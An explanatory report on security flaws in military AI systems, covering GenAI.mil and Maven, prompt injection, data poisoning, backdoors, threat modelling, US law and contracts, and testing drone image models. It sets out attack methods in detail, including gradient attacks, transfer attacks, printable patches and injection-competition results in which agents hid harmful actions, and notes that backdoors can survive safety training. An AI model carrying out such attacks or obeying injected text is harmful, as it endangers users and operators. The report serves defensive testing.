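# Finding and fixing security flaws in military AI systems and the AI tools that armed forces use

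## What makes flaws in military AI different from ordinary software flaws

Military AI security is a branch of computer security that deals with weaknesses in the artificial intelligence armed forces use, from image recognition in drones to chatbots that help headquarters staff write memos. A weakness counts as a vulnerability, or flaw, if an attacker could use it, whether or not anyone has. Defence programmes have long experience with flaws in ordinary software, and much of it applies to AI. But an AI system gets most of its behaviour from data, while an ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. This difference changes what a flaw is, how people find it and what they can do about it.

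### Where armed forces use AI

The largest deployment with public figures is GenAI.mil, a portal that the US Department of Defense (DoD) opened in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial language models. By September 2026, more than half of the department's 3 million personnel had used it (1.7 million people), and about 500,000 used it more or less daily (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). At the start of the second Trump administration, some 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. The exact number of GenAI.mil users is a little uncertain, because Edwards (2026, *Cameron Stanley*) had already given the 1.7 million figure in July, and Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reported more than 2 million a day after Harper's story.

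The portal started with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026, DoD added versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the DoD cloud rating for sensitive but unclassified data, and officials plan to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks too. Staff have also used the portal to build more than 100,000 agents, which are language models that can use tools such as search, email or databases to carry out a task.

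The Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform, is closer to combat. It grew out of Project Maven, an effort to detect and classify objects in drone video, according to *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs* from the Washington think tank CSIS. All US combatant commands now use Maven, and it is spreading into logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). NATO (2026) announced that its own version reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, judges that cheap, semi-autonomous drones are reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East.

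### A drone and a staff assistant

Two imaginary but typical systems serve as examples throughout. One is a small reconnaissance drone with a camera and an image model. The model marks and labels vehicles in each video frame, and an operator or a command system acts on the labels. The model runs on the drone's own computer because the enemy may jam the radio link.

The other is a staff assistant, a commercial language model on a portal like GenAI.mil that reads documents and email, searches databases and drafts or sends messages. A DoD team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built one such agent, which cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* describes an agent designer that lets users build their own.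 Some of what such a model reads comes from outside. Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against cached Google search results, and some service members worry about what those results might bring in, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

In both systems the AI component is the trained model together with the data, files and software needed to run it.

### How a model works

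The drone's image model is a long calculation. The software takes each frame as a grid of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it has a position and a score for each possible object. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. Developers typically give it random starting weights and a large set of pictures in which people have marked the vehicles. For each picture, the program measures how far the model's output is from the human label (the "loss"), works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it slightly. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights and install the model. In symbols, the model computes *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the image and *w* the weights, and training looks for the *w* with the lowest average loss over the labelled pictures.

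A language model does the same with text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well. Further training then steers it towards useful answers. To run the staff assistant, an application joins its standing instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence. The model produces a token, the application appends it, and the cycle repeats. If the output contains a request for a tool, such as a database search, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the same sequence.

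Much the same program code could run a model that finds trucks or one that finds tumours. The two models differ in their weights. Even a small image model has millions of weights, and usually no single one stands for "truck". People find out what a model does mostly by trying it, because an engineer could read every line of code and still not know what the model will do with a picture it has never processed. For the same reason, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, warns that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they often can audit open-source software.

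### Ordinary flaws and model flaws

SQL injection is a classic example of an ordinary software flaw. It occurs when a website's code inserts whatever a visitor types into a form directly into a database command. A visitor who types database commands into the form can then get the database to run them, and may read or change records. The flaw is in particular lines of code, so the maker can identify the affected versions, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities can list it under a unique number, called a CVE. The repair, known as a parameterised query, passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs it. A site that installs this patch no longer has the flaw.

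Prompt injection occurs when a language model wrongly treats text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI tool that reads a CV in which the candidate has hidden an order to approve the application. He thinks it is dangerous to liken this to SQL injection, in which a database mistakes data for commands. Parameterised queries keep commands and data separate in a database, but a language model processes both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training the model to give priority to some instructions or by marking off outside text, but he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the flaw completely.

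*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models working as agents in 41 invented scenarios. Each participant controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a code file. Usually, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model continued at a roughly steady pace until the end, so participants do not seem to have been running out of effective attacks.

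The risk from a 0.5% success rate depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance passes 50% on the 139th try at a 0.5% success rate, and on the eighth at 8.5%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures. The competition's conditions also favored attackers, who saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones have since come out, so the exact percentages are out of date.

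The most important result for security practice is that some attack strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A security officer can tell whether a machine has a flaw in ordinary software by looking up the version number. For a language model, the officer can assume that some form of the flaw is present, and has to ask how often an attack succeeds and what it could do.

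Retraining an image model on altered pictures can make an attack fail more often without ruling it out. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography. Most defences are used because they seem to work. In security, a patch removes a flaw, while a mitigation makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Most so-called fixes for model flaws are mitigations, and some argue that certain flaws can never be patched.

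Flaws in ordinary software can also take years to fix. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the flaw was first described, and it took years of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

### The classes of flaw

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. For example, someone could change a vehicle's surface so that the drone's model fails to detect the vehicle or misidentifies it. Researchers have made image models misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs, and Vassilev and colleagues list lidar, radar and infrared images among the possible targets.

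Prompt injection is the counterpart for language models. It is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the attacker's text arrives in a document, web page or message that the model reads. The staff assistant is mainly exposed to the indirect form, because an outsider who cannot log in can still send an email.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants data that changes what a model learns or retrieves. The attacker might add mislabelled pictures to the drone's training set, or a false document to the files that the assistant searches. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. Poisoned data can create one, and so can a supplier who tampers with the model's weights. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that the hidden behaviour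 can survive later safety training.

Model extraction means reconstructing a model, or a working copy of it, from its answers to queries. Weight theft is simpler because the attacker just copies the file containing the model's weights. Either attack compromises secrecy and also gives the attacker a model on which to test adversarial inputs before using them against the real system.

The last class is flaws in the surrounding software, such as the programs that load model files, the connectors to databases, and the permissions. These are mostly ordinary bugs that can be patched in the usual way. NIST's taxonomy leaves them to conventional cybersecurity, but a programme office (the team that buys, fields and maintains a system) cannot do the same, because these flaws determine how much harm a model flaw causes. David C's rule of thumb is to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker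 direct use of every tool the model can reach. After such an attack, an assistant that can only summarise a file will mislead its reader, while one that can send mail may leak the file.

### Attacks and honest errors

Models also fail without enemy interference. Snow, dust or a type of truck that was not in the training pictures can make the drone miss a vehicle. Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from their taxonomy. DARPA, the US military research agency, makes a similar distinction in *SABER*, its programme to build a red team (a group authorised to attack systems to find their weaknesses) for battlefield AI. DARPA says much earlier work on robustness dealt with natural changes in the environment, which is a different problem from deliberate manipulation.

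Accuracy under ordinary conditions and resistance to attack need different tests. Suppose a drone's model finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in trial footage. That figure is an average over scenes that nobody designed to defeat the model. An opponent looks for scenes where the model fails and then creates more of them, so the 95% figure doesn't show how well the model will perform under attack.

An attack on a military AI system and an accidental failure can look identical in the field, because the operator sees only a missing label. There is also no reliable way to detect adversarial inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting them is equivalent to building a model that classifies them correctly, which is itself hard. The word "incident" therefore covers both attacks on a system and events in which the system caused or nearly caused harm. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with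 securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* reports that lawmakers asked DoD whether AI systems had played a part in a deadly strike on an Iranian school in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Even if AI was involved, investigators would still have to establish whether the cause was old data, a model error, a human decision or interference.

### What is special to defence

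Drones come down over enemy territory, and the enemy collects them. Anyone who recovers usable weights has white-box access, which means they can run the model and study it from the inside. They can then keep the weights fixed and adjust a picture to fool the model, using the same arithmetic that training used to adjust the weights. A state's engineers can do this in a laboratory for months without leaving a trace in DoD's logs. The staff assistant is less exposed because it runs on guarded servers. An outsider has at most black-box access, the ability to send queries, and more often can only plant text and hope that the assistant reads it.

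A drone that works without a communications link is also hard to monitor and slow to update. To fit a model onto a small computer, engineers often store its weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. Vassilev and colleagues warn that these compressed models keep the flaws of the original and add some of their own. They advise continuous monitoring, but a drone cannot send back data while its link is jammed.

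DoD also depends on commercial models. The public can use models closely related to those on GenAI.mil, and attacks that work on one model often work on another, so an adversary can practice attacks on them with a paid account. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether DoD has the data it needs to examine proprietary systems and monitor their performance. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has said that DoD must write better contracts, and The Record adds that contracts designed for fixed hardware are poorly suited to software that changes constantly.

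A military can also lose a supplier. DoD had planned to offer Anthropic's Claude on the portal, but the company insisted on terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. DoD declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from national security systems. A district judge ruled against the government in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Any programme that has to replace its model for such reasons must test the new one from the beginning.

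The stakes also differ. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. At that pace, people have less time to check each target and are less likely to notice that one is mislabeled.

Secrecy makes these problems harder for outsiders to judge. The Brennan Center complains that even basic facts about which systems DoD is adopting, and how well they work, are often hidden from Congress and the public. DoD does not fully understand the risks either. US law now requires it to address these threats, but DARPA notes that researchers have mostly tested their attacks in simulations or under controlled physical conditions, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. Mud, motion and distance may defeat many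 attacks that work in a laboratory, but DARPA still considers the operational security risks of battlefield AI to "remain largely unknown".

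## Mapping the system, its owners and its attackers

Before anyone can test a military AI system, the programme office has to know what is in it, who is responsible for each part and who might attack it. Some offices lack some of this information. DoD has more than 300 AI projects in development. When the congressional watchdog GAO surveyed officials from ten of them, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

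### The inventory

The reconnaissance drone's inventory starts with the model file and its version. A copy of the model compressed to fit the drone's computer needs its own entry. The office also records the training pictures and who labelled them, the software that runs the model, the camera, the processor, and the company responsible for each.

For the staff assistant, the model may be the shortest entry, because the office may know little more than its name and version. Most of the work is listing the standing instructions, the databases and document stores the assistant searches, any web results it receives, and every tool it can call, with each tool's permissions. The list goes out of date quickly because staff keep building new agents.

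Staff also use AI that nobody has approved. *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), a software instruction that DoD issued in September under its newer name, the Department of War, bars them from entering non-public information into generative AI services unless those services run on DoD systems and have DoD's approval. It also requires DoD organisations to keep an automated inventory of commercial software and online subscriptions, and to connect it to monitoring tools that can find unauthorised programs. This should detect a forbidden program on a government laptop, but it won't detect a captain pasting a draft order into a chatbot on a personal phone, so the office also has to ask people what they use.

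DoD has a legal reason to find out where a model came from. Congress has banned DoD from using AI from DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally, unless the Secretary grants a waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Companies often build products by further training a model that somebody else released, so the name on the contract may not show where the model originally came from.

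### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials is a formal record of a program's components and how they depend on one another. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, a security team can search these records for every system that contains the library.

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including CISA in the United States and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published a voluntary list of what such a record should contain for AI (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The list sorts about 50 fields into seven groups: the record itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The model fields include the version, the producer, known weaknesses and any earlier model the developers started from. The system fields include data flows to outside services, such as web searches.

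One of the most useful fields is the hash of the model file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one weight gives a different string. The drone's programme office can compute the hash of the file on a drone and compare it with the hash in the supplier's record. If they match, the office has the file that the supplier listed. A match does not show that the file is safe, because a supplier who unknowingly trained a backdoor into the model with poisoned data would still publish a correct hash.

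For a closed commercial model, the office may not have a file to check, in which case the G7 agencies tell whoever writes the record to enter "unknown". Training data is a bigger gap. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, that many of the largest suppliers treat their training data and its origins as trade secrets. The fields that matter most for detecting poisoning will therefore often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep those fields and mark them as known unknowns, partly to put pressure on suppliers. These blanks are also useful to a programme office because they show which risks only testing can address.

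They also criticise the G7 list because its "minimum elements" are voluntary, which makes them hard to use as a minimum, and because some fields, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in quite differently. They propose a shorter core list and suggest that, in the meantime, buyers require suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. That seems a better starting point for defence contracts, since an office can ask about a particular dataset or component without waiting for international agreement on a format.

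Even a complete record of a system's parts gives little information about how the system behaves. Friedman and Leiserson note that agents pull in outside data and may exist only for the length of a task, so no list of parts can capture their state at a given moment. The G7 agencies considered including a field for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, partly because countries may handle the matter through other rules. A defence programme should add that field, because the same image model does far more damage when a command system acts on its labels automatically than when an operator checks each one.

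DoD has adopted the idea only in part. A draft of its software instruction introduced an "AI Bill of Materials", according to Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*. The final version requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that teams use "to generate or test software". That wording plainly covers a coding assistant, but it is much less clear whether it covers the image model on a drone. The instruction also requires an ordinary bill of materials for all software. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, calls for a proper standard for AI.

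### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system and how. For each attack, it sets out the attacker's goal, what they know, what they can access and what resources the attempt would take. The simplest way to write one is to start with an outcome that would hurt the mission, such as the drone failing to report a column of vehicles, and work backwards to who could cause it and through which entry in the inventory.

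A first draft for the two example systems might look like this:

| System | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Keep vehicles out of the video labels | The exact weights, from a captured drone | The appearance of the attacker's own vehicles | Expensive laboratory work once, then little per vehicle |
| Drone | Install a backdoor | How the supplier gathers pictures and trains | The training data, or an employee of the supplier | High, and slow |
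| Assistant | Leak files | A similar public model and a guess at the tools | Email that the assistant will read | Cents per attempt |
| Assistant | Give staff false information | What staff are likely to search for | A web page or shared document | Low |
| Assistant | Obtain records beyond one's clearance | The assistant's tools and permissions | A valid login | Little money, but a risk of arrest |

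For the cost column, suppose each malicious email costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, one success costs *c*/*p* on average. At ten cents an email and a 0.5% success rate, the lowest in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a success costs $20. A model that was fooled a tenth as often would raise that to $200, which a foreign intelligence service could still easily afford. The defender gains more by limiting what a successful email can do, or by detecting failed attempts, since an attacker who gets caught may lose the whole operation.

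The drone's attacker pays mostly at the start. If the laboratory work costs *F* and altering each vehicle costs *v*, protecting *n* vehicles costs *F*/*n* + *v* per vehicle. For an army with 1,000 vehicles, a million dollars of research adds only $1,000 to the cost of each. The drone programme makes the attack easier if it puts the same weights on every drone, because capturing one drone exposes the whole fleet. Changing the weights would make the attacker repeat some of the work, though perhaps not much, because attacks often carry over between similar models.

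These figures are invented. Real ones would be rough guesses, but they would still help a team decide what to test. For the first row, testers need the weights, because a test that allowed only queries would underestimate that attacker. For the third row, they need an outside email account and permission to make hundreds of attempts.

Teams can start from DoD's security guide, which relies heavily on ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. The guide matches threats to each stage of a system's life. Its threats for the buying stage include poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and vulnerable cloud services. The threat model needs to be reviewed whenever the inventory changes. For example, if an office gives its assistant a tool for sending mail, the threat in the "leak files" row becomes much more serious.

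### Who must act under US law

Congress gave DoD two AI security tasks in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The first, in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), was to produce a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days (by 16 June 2026), covering testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training. The second required the Secretary of Defense to review current practice and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. That report must identify gaps and assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI, including models from foreign countries of concern.

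The law names seven threats that the policy must address:

- model serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in a model file
- model tampering
- data leakage
- adversarial prompt injection
- model extraction
- model jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training
- supply chain attacks

This list fits the staff assistant better than the drone. It does not mention altered images or objects that fool a vision model, which are probably the drone's most obvious problem. It also does not name data poisoning, although that could count as a supply chain attack. Since the law introduces the list with "including", DoD can and should go further. Either way, the policy must set standards for resilience against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

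The second task concerns contractors. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires DoD to write a security framework for the AI it buys, and to bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI to follow it. The framework covers data poisoning, insider threats, tampering and theft, as well as monitoring and incident reporting. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, whose protection must be similar to that of national security systems. DoD must impose these requirements through its procurement rules (DFARS) "or take other similar action". It must also build the framework on existing schemes such as CMMC, which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their networks.

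On 13 July 2026, DoD suspended the next phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have required many contractors to get certification from outside assessors. For now, programme offices can ask only for self-assessments, according to the National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation*. CMMC was already poorly suited to AI security, because a contractor could protect its network perfectly and still deliver an image model that a painted panel can fool.

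DoD does not appear to have published the policy, the report or the framework by early December 2026. They may still exist, since the report goes to congressional committees and neither section requires DoD to publish any of them. The framework is the least likely of the three to be finished. Section 1513 required a progress update by 16 June but set no deadline for the framework itself, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out, and CMMC took years to get from law to practice. The September software instruction, issued after both section 1512 deadlines, still refers teams to older guidance for AI security requirements, which is another sign that the new documents may be unfinished.

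That guidance is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (July 2025). It separates the AI model from the "infrastructure layer" of computers and software that hosts it. The infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate, in which an official formally accepts the security risk of running it on a military network. The model gets its own security assessment, and the evidence goes into the same file. If the team cannot resolve a serious finding before deployment, the authorising official can refuse permission or allow deployment with a written justification.

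The guide spreads the work among seven groups: data scientists, privacy officers, cybersecurity teams, system and data owners, AI developers, lawyers and users. Some flaws could easily have no owner. Prompt injection, for example, comes from how the model works, but the harm depends on permissions that the system owner grants. A programme office would do well to name one person for each row of its threat model. The guide is mostly advice, and DoD organisations can choose how to follow it and set their own tolerance for risk. It does not apply retroactively to systems in operation, though DoD wants organisations to use it in their annual reviews.

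A separate team must produce a standard method for assessing DoD's AI models by June 2027 and apply it to all major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) observe in *The NDAA* that "major" means at least 500 users a year, which could leave out powerful systems that only a few people use. A specialised drone unit might well have fewer than 500 users.

Britain relies more on named senior people. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, has the ministry's main organisations appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, whereas the American authorising official answers for the risk of a particular system. NATO's 2021 AI strategy is much less specific. Its members agreed that humans must be clearly responsible for military AI, but the strategy leaves members to decide which people. None of these arrangements settles what a supplier owes the buyer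 when someone finds a flaw, which depends largely on the contract.

### Rights to put in the contract

A programme office first needs permission to attack the model. DoD's software instruction requires continuous or periodic adversarial testing of software in development, including running applications. But a commercial chatbot may run on the supplier's own service, and the ordinary terms of use may forbid attempts to get round the safeguards. The contract should specify who may test, on which accounts and how often, and bar the supplier from suspending those accounts during testing. For the drone, the office needs the right to copy the weights and study them in a government laboratory, because an enemy who recovers a drone could study them without the supplier's permission.

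Access to logs matters most after something goes wrong. Investigators of a leak through the staff assistant would want to know which email the model had read, which tools it called and which version was running. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains that existing DFARS rules require many contractors to report cyber incidents, preserve images of affected systems and give DoD access to equipment. These rules help somewhat, but a disk image won't contain the model's inputs if nobody recorded them. The Department of War instruction goes further for AI that DoD uses to develop software, requiring that designated authorities be able to audit and monitor its use. An office buying any other kind of assistant should ask for the same.

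Notice of model changes is becoming more important because models change so fast. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DoD to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. A supplier can invalidate months of tests by replacing a hosted model, even if the product keeps its name. The office therefore needs advance notice and continued access to the old version while it tests the new one. It also needs notice of smaller changes, such as a new safety filter, because these can alter how often an attack succeeds.

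The rules on notice of flaws are stronger. DoD organisations must require vendors to report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities within a set time, as a condition of using their software. Deciding what counts is difficult. A supplier might reasonably think that a new prompt injection technique is an example of a known weakness, while the office would want to hear about it the same day. The contract should therefore give examples and a threshold, such as any attack that makes an agent use a tool without authorisation. A Senate bill would make some of this reporting a legal duty for the largest AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

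### Cost and delay

Contractors' main complaint about security rules is that they cost too much, especially for small companies. The best-documented objections concern CMMC. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that compliance is estimated to cost small businesses more than $7 billion, and that government research suggested the next phase would drive many companies out of defence work. DoD accepted enough of this argument to suspend that phase.

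Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for the AI framework because its requirements are not public, but the concern is still reasonable. Friedman and Leiserson, who want more transparency, warn that unclear rules could lead companies to spend money collecting data that does little to reduce risk. A small drone maker would also find it harder than Google to keep a permanent security team for its models. These are good reasons to match the requirements to the system, as section 1513 already requires. They are weaker arguments against the four contract rights, which need no outside certification, though companies would still have to pay for log storage and time with testers.

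Delay is the harder objection. Courtney reports that authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three of the services he studied, so an office cannot meet Hegseth's 30-day target by following the usual process. Under Section 1513, DoD must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and the statement in Hegseth's memo that "speed wins" suggests that DoD will favour speed. Basumallik and colleagues think that Congress may have to press DoD to take tampering and similar risks seriously. Speed and security are not entirely at odds, since Hegseth has also made secure use part of DoD's definition of "responsible AI", according to Lawfare. But DoD has few people to help programmes reconcile the two. GAO found that the division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that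 DoD was unlikely to fill the rest.

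## Testing image and sensor models against adversarial inputs

The most capable attacker in the drone's threat model recovers the model's weights from a crashed aircraft, then repaints or covers its own vehicles so that the model misses them. To find out how well that would work, testers must carry out the attack themselves. They start on a computer, where each attempt takes little time or money, and then repeat the successful attacks outdoors.

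### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker who has the weights runs training in reverse, changing the picture to raise the loss. If *x* is the picture, *y* the correct label and δ the change, the attacker's problem is to

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ, *w*), *y*) while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where *L* is the loss, ‖δ‖ the size of the change and ε the largest size allowed. Testers have to decide how to measure size. One common measure is the largest change to any single value in the picture. If the values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 allows a change of 3% of the range everywhere, which most people would not notice. Another is Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Neither measure suits a painted panel, which can have any colours but covers only part of the vehicle.

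The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Software computes the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each value in the picture. It then raises every value with a positive slope by ε and lowers every value with a negative slope by ε:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a model multiplied 100,000 pixel values by weights of about 0.001 and added the results. Changing each value by 0.01 in the right direction would shift the total by about 1.

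In real models, the slopes change as the picture changes, so a repeated attack, usually called projected gradient descent, takes a small step, trims any change that exceeds ε, recomputes the slopes and steps again. It may take tens or hundreds of steps from each of several random starting points. This attack is normally much stronger than a single step, so surviving only the one-step attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

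An attack can also fail because the testers ran it badly. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated printed decals on vehicle roofs. Their first attempt against one model succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, hardly more than a decal with an unoptimised design. The optimisation had gone wrong, and after they fixed it, the rate rose to 5.9%. Before calling a model robust, testers should check that the optimisation made progress and try at least one other method.

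### Attacks without the weights

An attacker with black-box access can use only the model's answers. If these include confidence scores, the attacker can alter the picture slightly, see whether the score rises or falls, and use this to estimate the slope of the score with respect to the picture. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and change it in small steps towards the intended picture, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong.

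Both methods need many queries. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, so attackers search along a limited number of directions instead of measuring the slope for every value, but they may still need thousands of queries. An enemy can rarely make that many to a drone in flight, so query-only attacks matter more for image models that run on servers.

A transfer attack doesn't require querying the target model. The attacker optimises the change on a substitute model, which may be home-made or copied, and hopes that it also works on the target. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, 2022) measured how much effectiveness an attacker loses this way. The researchers trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures, and attacked it with the one-step method.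 Without an attack, the classifier was right 73% of the time.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping everything secret saved only ten percentage points of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the substitute model's training images to imitate an attacker with a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. They warn that the figures will differ for other models. They also changed pixels directly, which an enemy on the ground cannot do. Still, a programme office should not count on secrecy to protect the drone.

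It is hard to predict whether an attack optimised against one model will work on another. Shrestha and colleagues optimised one decal against two models and then tried it on others. It succeeded in about 15% of cases against one of the original two, a small segmentation model, which labels every pixel in an image. It succeeded in less than 2% of cases against a larger model from the same family, but in 78% against an unrelated model. Much of the 78% remained after they subtracted the effect of an unoptimised decal. Testers who try an attack on only one substitute model could easily overestimate or underestimate how well it would work on the real target.

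### Making an attack survive the camera

The owner of a truck cannot edit the drone's video, but can put a patch on the truck. The patch has to work from angles and distances that the attacker does not choose, in changing light, and in colours that a printer can produce. Attackers deal with this by optimising the average result over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. If *p* is the patch and *t* a random combination of rotation, scaling, lighting and noise, they look for the *p* that maximises the average of

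*L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, *p*), *w*), *y*)

over many pictures *x* and many draws of *t*. In each round, software pastes the patch into training pictures, varies its appearance, averages the slopes and adjusts the patch. Attackers often add penalties for colours that the printer cannot match and for fine detail that the camera would blur.

A patch meant to work on every vehicle and from every view is less effective than one made for a single frame. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable patch for each of 24 simulated frames, and all 24 succeeded. Their general patch, also printable, succeeded on 42% of the same frames. Outside the area they covered, the custom patches removed 26% of the vehicle's pixels from the model's output, compared with 3% for the general patch. A picture of a model missing an entire vehicle may therefore show an attack optimised for that one frame, which no one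 could prepare in the field.

Distance weakens a patch because fewer pixels cover it. A decal two metres wide is about 36 pixels across if each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. At twice the distance, it spans only 18 pixels in the same camera's image, and the finer detail averages out. In the simulation, success against the small segmentation model fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Success also varied with camera angle, from 29% when the camera looked almost straight down to zero when it looked more than 60 degrees from vertical.

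### A test sequence

Each stage of a sensible test programme adds conditions that the one before it left out.

| Stage | What testers do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Paste the pattern into recorded footage, using the real weights | A cheap estimate of the worst case |
| Printed | Print it and photograph it with the drone's own camera | Ink, gloss, lens and video compression |
| Outdoors | Mount it on a full-size vehicle | Sunlight, weather, dirt and background |
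| Moving, at operational range | Fly a normal mission over a moving vehicle | Blur, changing angles, fewer pixels and tracking |
| Several sensors | Repeat with thermal cameras, radar or a second aircraft | The chance that another sensor still finds the vehicle |

Digital testing is good for discarding attacks that fail even in perfect conditions, but it is less reliable for ranking the rest. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared a patch on a car's roof with printed strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital tests on a street scene, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 81% and the roof patch by 71%. When the researchers printed both and filmed them from a building, the roof patch worked better. Testers should therefore try several designs outdoors, even if one did clearly better in digital tests.

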